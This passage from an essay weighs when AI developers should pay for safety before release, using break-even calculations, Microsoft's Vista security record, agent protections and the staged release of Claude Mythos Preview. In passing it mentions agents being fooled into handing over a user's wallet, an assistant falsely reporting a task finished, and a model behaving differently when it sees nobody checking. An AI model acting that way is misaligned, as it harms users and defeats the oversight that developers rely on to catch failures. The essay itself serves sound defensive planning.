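Uncertainty about the method of attack has a larger effect. If attackers could use any of five equally likely methods, a defence that blocks only one has a one in five chance of blocking the right one, so the threshold is five times as high. When the damage is $2 million, the threshold is 110%, so buying the defence early is never worthwhile. When the damage is $20 million, it is 24%. A spending limit that works against all five methods avoids this problem.

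The two columns can also describe the same product from different points of view. Suppose an attack would do $20 million of damage, of which the company would bear only $2 million. At a 10% chance of attack, the expected cost of waiting is about $2.1 million in total but only about $450,000 for the company. The company saves money by waiting, even though spending $1 million now would be better overall.

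The calculation also counts a 5% chance of losing $20 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. If losing $20 million would bankrupt a company, or if its product could do serious, irreversible harm, the company should pay for safety before release even when the probability of loss is too low to justify the spending by this calculation.

### Did early spending work for Microsoft?

Microsoft launched a programme of security work during development, the Security Development Lifecycle, in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Windows Vista went through the programme, while its predecessor, Windows XP, had not. Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, compared the first year of each. ITBusiness.ca reports these figures from his study:

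| | Vista, first year | XP, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 36 | 65 |
| Known flaws not yet fixed | 30 | 54 |
| Total | 66 | 119 |
| Days with new patches | 9 | 26 |

The 119 is almost certainly XP's total for its own first year, because Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1* labels both its Vista and XP figures "year 1". Clark and colleagues' honeymoon study instead treats the 119 as XP's count during Vista's first year, when XP was about six years old, and gives XP only 28 vulnerabilities in its own first year. On those numbers, Vista did more than twice as badly as XP had when it was new. But the 65 flaws that Microsoft fixed in XP in year 1 already exceed 28. It isn't clear what the 28 counts, so the claim that XP had fewer reported flaws when new than six years later is also doubtful.

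On Microsoft's figures, Vista had 45% fewer known flaws than XP, but the programme may not explain the whole difference. Fewer people may have been looking for flaws in Vista. SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* quotes a critic who knew of no business, military or federal organisation running Vista, and who thought malware writers therefore had no reason to target it. According to Computerworld's *Microsoft: Vista 'most secure Windows'*, the year that Jones counted began in November 2006, about two months before consumers could buy Vista. But researchers probably had better tools in 2007 than when XP was new, which would have raised Vista's count.

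Vista also contained a lot of older code. Clark and colleagues found that 61% of Vista's vulnerabilities came from earlier versions of Windows. If that share held in the first year, only about 26 of the 66 flaws were in new code. The programme could prevent developers from adding flaws, but they still had to find the old ones to remove them.

The fall in the number of patch days is more misleading. A customer told a Microsoft employee that each patch day cost £30,000, so 17 fewer would save about £510,000 a year. But SC Magazine explains that Microsoft had not yet introduced its monthly patch schedule in XP's first year. Releasing patches together can produce most of this saving without making the software any more secure.

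An earlier comparison has similar problems. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which was an early test of the new methods. One bulletin can cover several flaws, so fewer bulletins don't necessarily mean fewer flaws. Microsoft's total for all products also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003, before the programme officially launched, although some of the security work had already begun.

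Jones acknowledged that his figures don't show which operating system is more secure. They also leave out what the programme cost and how much money attackers would otherwise have taken. Microsoft's experience is consistent with early work reducing the number of flaws, but it can't show whether the work paid for itself.

### What has to come before release

For an AI agent, the case for early spending is strongest for protections that work against many kinds of attack and are hard to add later, starting with limits on permissions. A developer can let an assistant read email but require the user's approval before it writes to a new address or spends money. If the developer grants broad permissions at launch and removes them a year later, customers will lose features they have paid for.

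Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after fooling the agent. An agent that runs in a separate environment, with only the files it needs for a task, can't hand over a cryptocurrency wallet stored elsewhere on the user's computer. OpenClaw's early users had much less of this protection.

A company also needs logs from the first day, because it can't record events after the fact. The logs should show what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved each action. The main argument for waiting is that the company can learn from attacks, and it can't do that without logs. The logs will also contain private data, so the company has to protect them.

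Finally, the developer needs a way to switch off one tool, cancel stolen keys or return to an earlier model without shutting down the whole product. Suppose an attack costs users $20,000 a day. They lose $400,000 if the developer takes 20 days to repair the flaw, but less than $1,000 if it switches off the affected tool within an hour of the first theft. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this protection.

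Testing before release can give companies some of the information they would otherwise get from attackers. Gavish writes that Google invites outside researchers to try unreleased features at live hacking events. If the testers find the weakest point, Google learns about it before anyone is harmed. Testers may not choose the same methods as criminals, so testing reduces the value of waiting for real attacks but doesn't remove it.

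Defences against particular attacks can more often wait, because most of the sentences that might fool an assistant will never appear in an attack. The developer can still prepare to respond quickly. According to Gavish, a faster process at Google produces 75% more attack variants for training and testing. Extra layers of defence can also wait if the existing ones limit the damage, though an extra layer helps only if it fails for different reasons from the others.

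### When to spend more or limit access

A company that plans to wait before paying for safety should decide in advance which signs will make it start. Once it has millions of customers, any restriction will cost it revenue, and its managers will have a reason to treat each warning as a false alarm. The signs below would be reasonable triggers for most AI agents.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent is about to get a new permission or connection | Repeat the break-even calculation and pay for defences before turning it on |
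| Testers find an attack that works repeatedly | Restrict the affected tool until a repair passes the same test |
| Attackers succeed against a similar product or the same model | Try their method and search the logs for earlier attempts |
| Criminals start selling a tool that works on the agent | Assume that attacks now cost less and spend more on defence |
| The company can't tell what its agent did | Limit access until the logs work |

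The first sign can appear before any attacker does. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack that would do $2 million of damage. The threshold in the example above is 22%, so the company should wait. Then it plans to let the assistant make payments, which would raise the possible damage to $20 million. The threshold falls to about 5%, so the company should pay for the defence before it turns payments on, even if the chance of an attack stays at 10%.

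The number of attempted attacks is a poor trigger for safety spending by itself, because thousands of unskilled newcomers can raise it without causing more harm. New methods and successful attacks matter more. Rising bounties are also hard to interpret, since a company may raise them for publicity.

The company also has to allow for the time it takes to build a defence. If attacks double every month and the defence takes three months to build, there will be eight times as many attacks by the time it is ready. A company that can tolerate 80 successful attacks a month should therefore start building the defence when it sees 10 a month. If it has already passed that point, it can limit access while it builds, for example by lowering spending caps or admitting fewer new users.

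### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can also limit access from the start. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

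The main danger in this case was that users would attack other people's systems with the model. Most of the damage would have fallen on outsiders, so Anthropic had less financial reason to prevent it than the total harm would justify. It delayed general access, which lost it some sales and gave some likely targets time to prepare.

Two months is a short time to fix the world's software, because some owners take far longer to install a patch. Members of Project Glasswing could use the model on their own software. Non-members benefited only if members fixed products that non-members also used, and only after installing the fixes.

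The value of the delay also depends on how dangerous the model was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If so, the greatest danger may have been to systems with known flaws that their owners had not yet patched. Two more months could help those owners a lot, but only if they used the time to install patches.

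A developer also learns more from a restricted release about what a model can do than about how people will attack its safeguards. Selected organisations have much less reason than criminals to evade the rules, so two months without trouble from them is weak evidence about what will happen when anyone can sign up. The general release of Fable 5 was a harder test of its safeguards, and Anthropic could still tighten them afterwards because it controlled the servers the model ran on.

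We can't tell how many attacks the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Even without evidence of an attack, the break-even calculation can support such a delay if the possible damage is large and the cost of waiting two months is modest.

### Problems that need no attacker

Some safety problems don't involve attackers. An assistant may send a confidential file to the wrong person, delete the wrong folder, give a dangerous dose of a medicine or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. A model may also have learned in training to pursue something its developer didn't intend. A bad update can cause the same failure for every user at once. Nagaraj and Lee point out that companies sharing a model can't protect themselves from this by running more copies of it.

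Mistakes like these begin with the first use and become more frequent as use grows. Suppose an assistant makes one harmful mistake in every 100,000 tasks, and each user gives it 10 tasks a day. In a trial with 200 users, it would make one about every 50 days. With 4 million users, it would make about 400 a day, even if nobody attacked it.

A year without attacks therefore gives a developer no information about these problems, but records of ordinary use do. A developer who would notice any harmful mistake, and sees none in 300,000 independent tasks, can be about 95% confident that the assistant makes such mistakes in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The trial with 200 users would need 150 days to reach 300,000 tasks.

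The estimate applies only to the kinds of tasks and permissions in the trial. A model that can only summarise text has no chance to misuse a bank account, so its good record is weak evidence of what it would do with access to one. A model might also behave differently when it sees signs that nobody is checking its work. More months of summaries wouldn't show how it would behave in either situation, so the developer has to test it with simulated accounts, and under varied levels of apparent supervision, before letting it handle real money.
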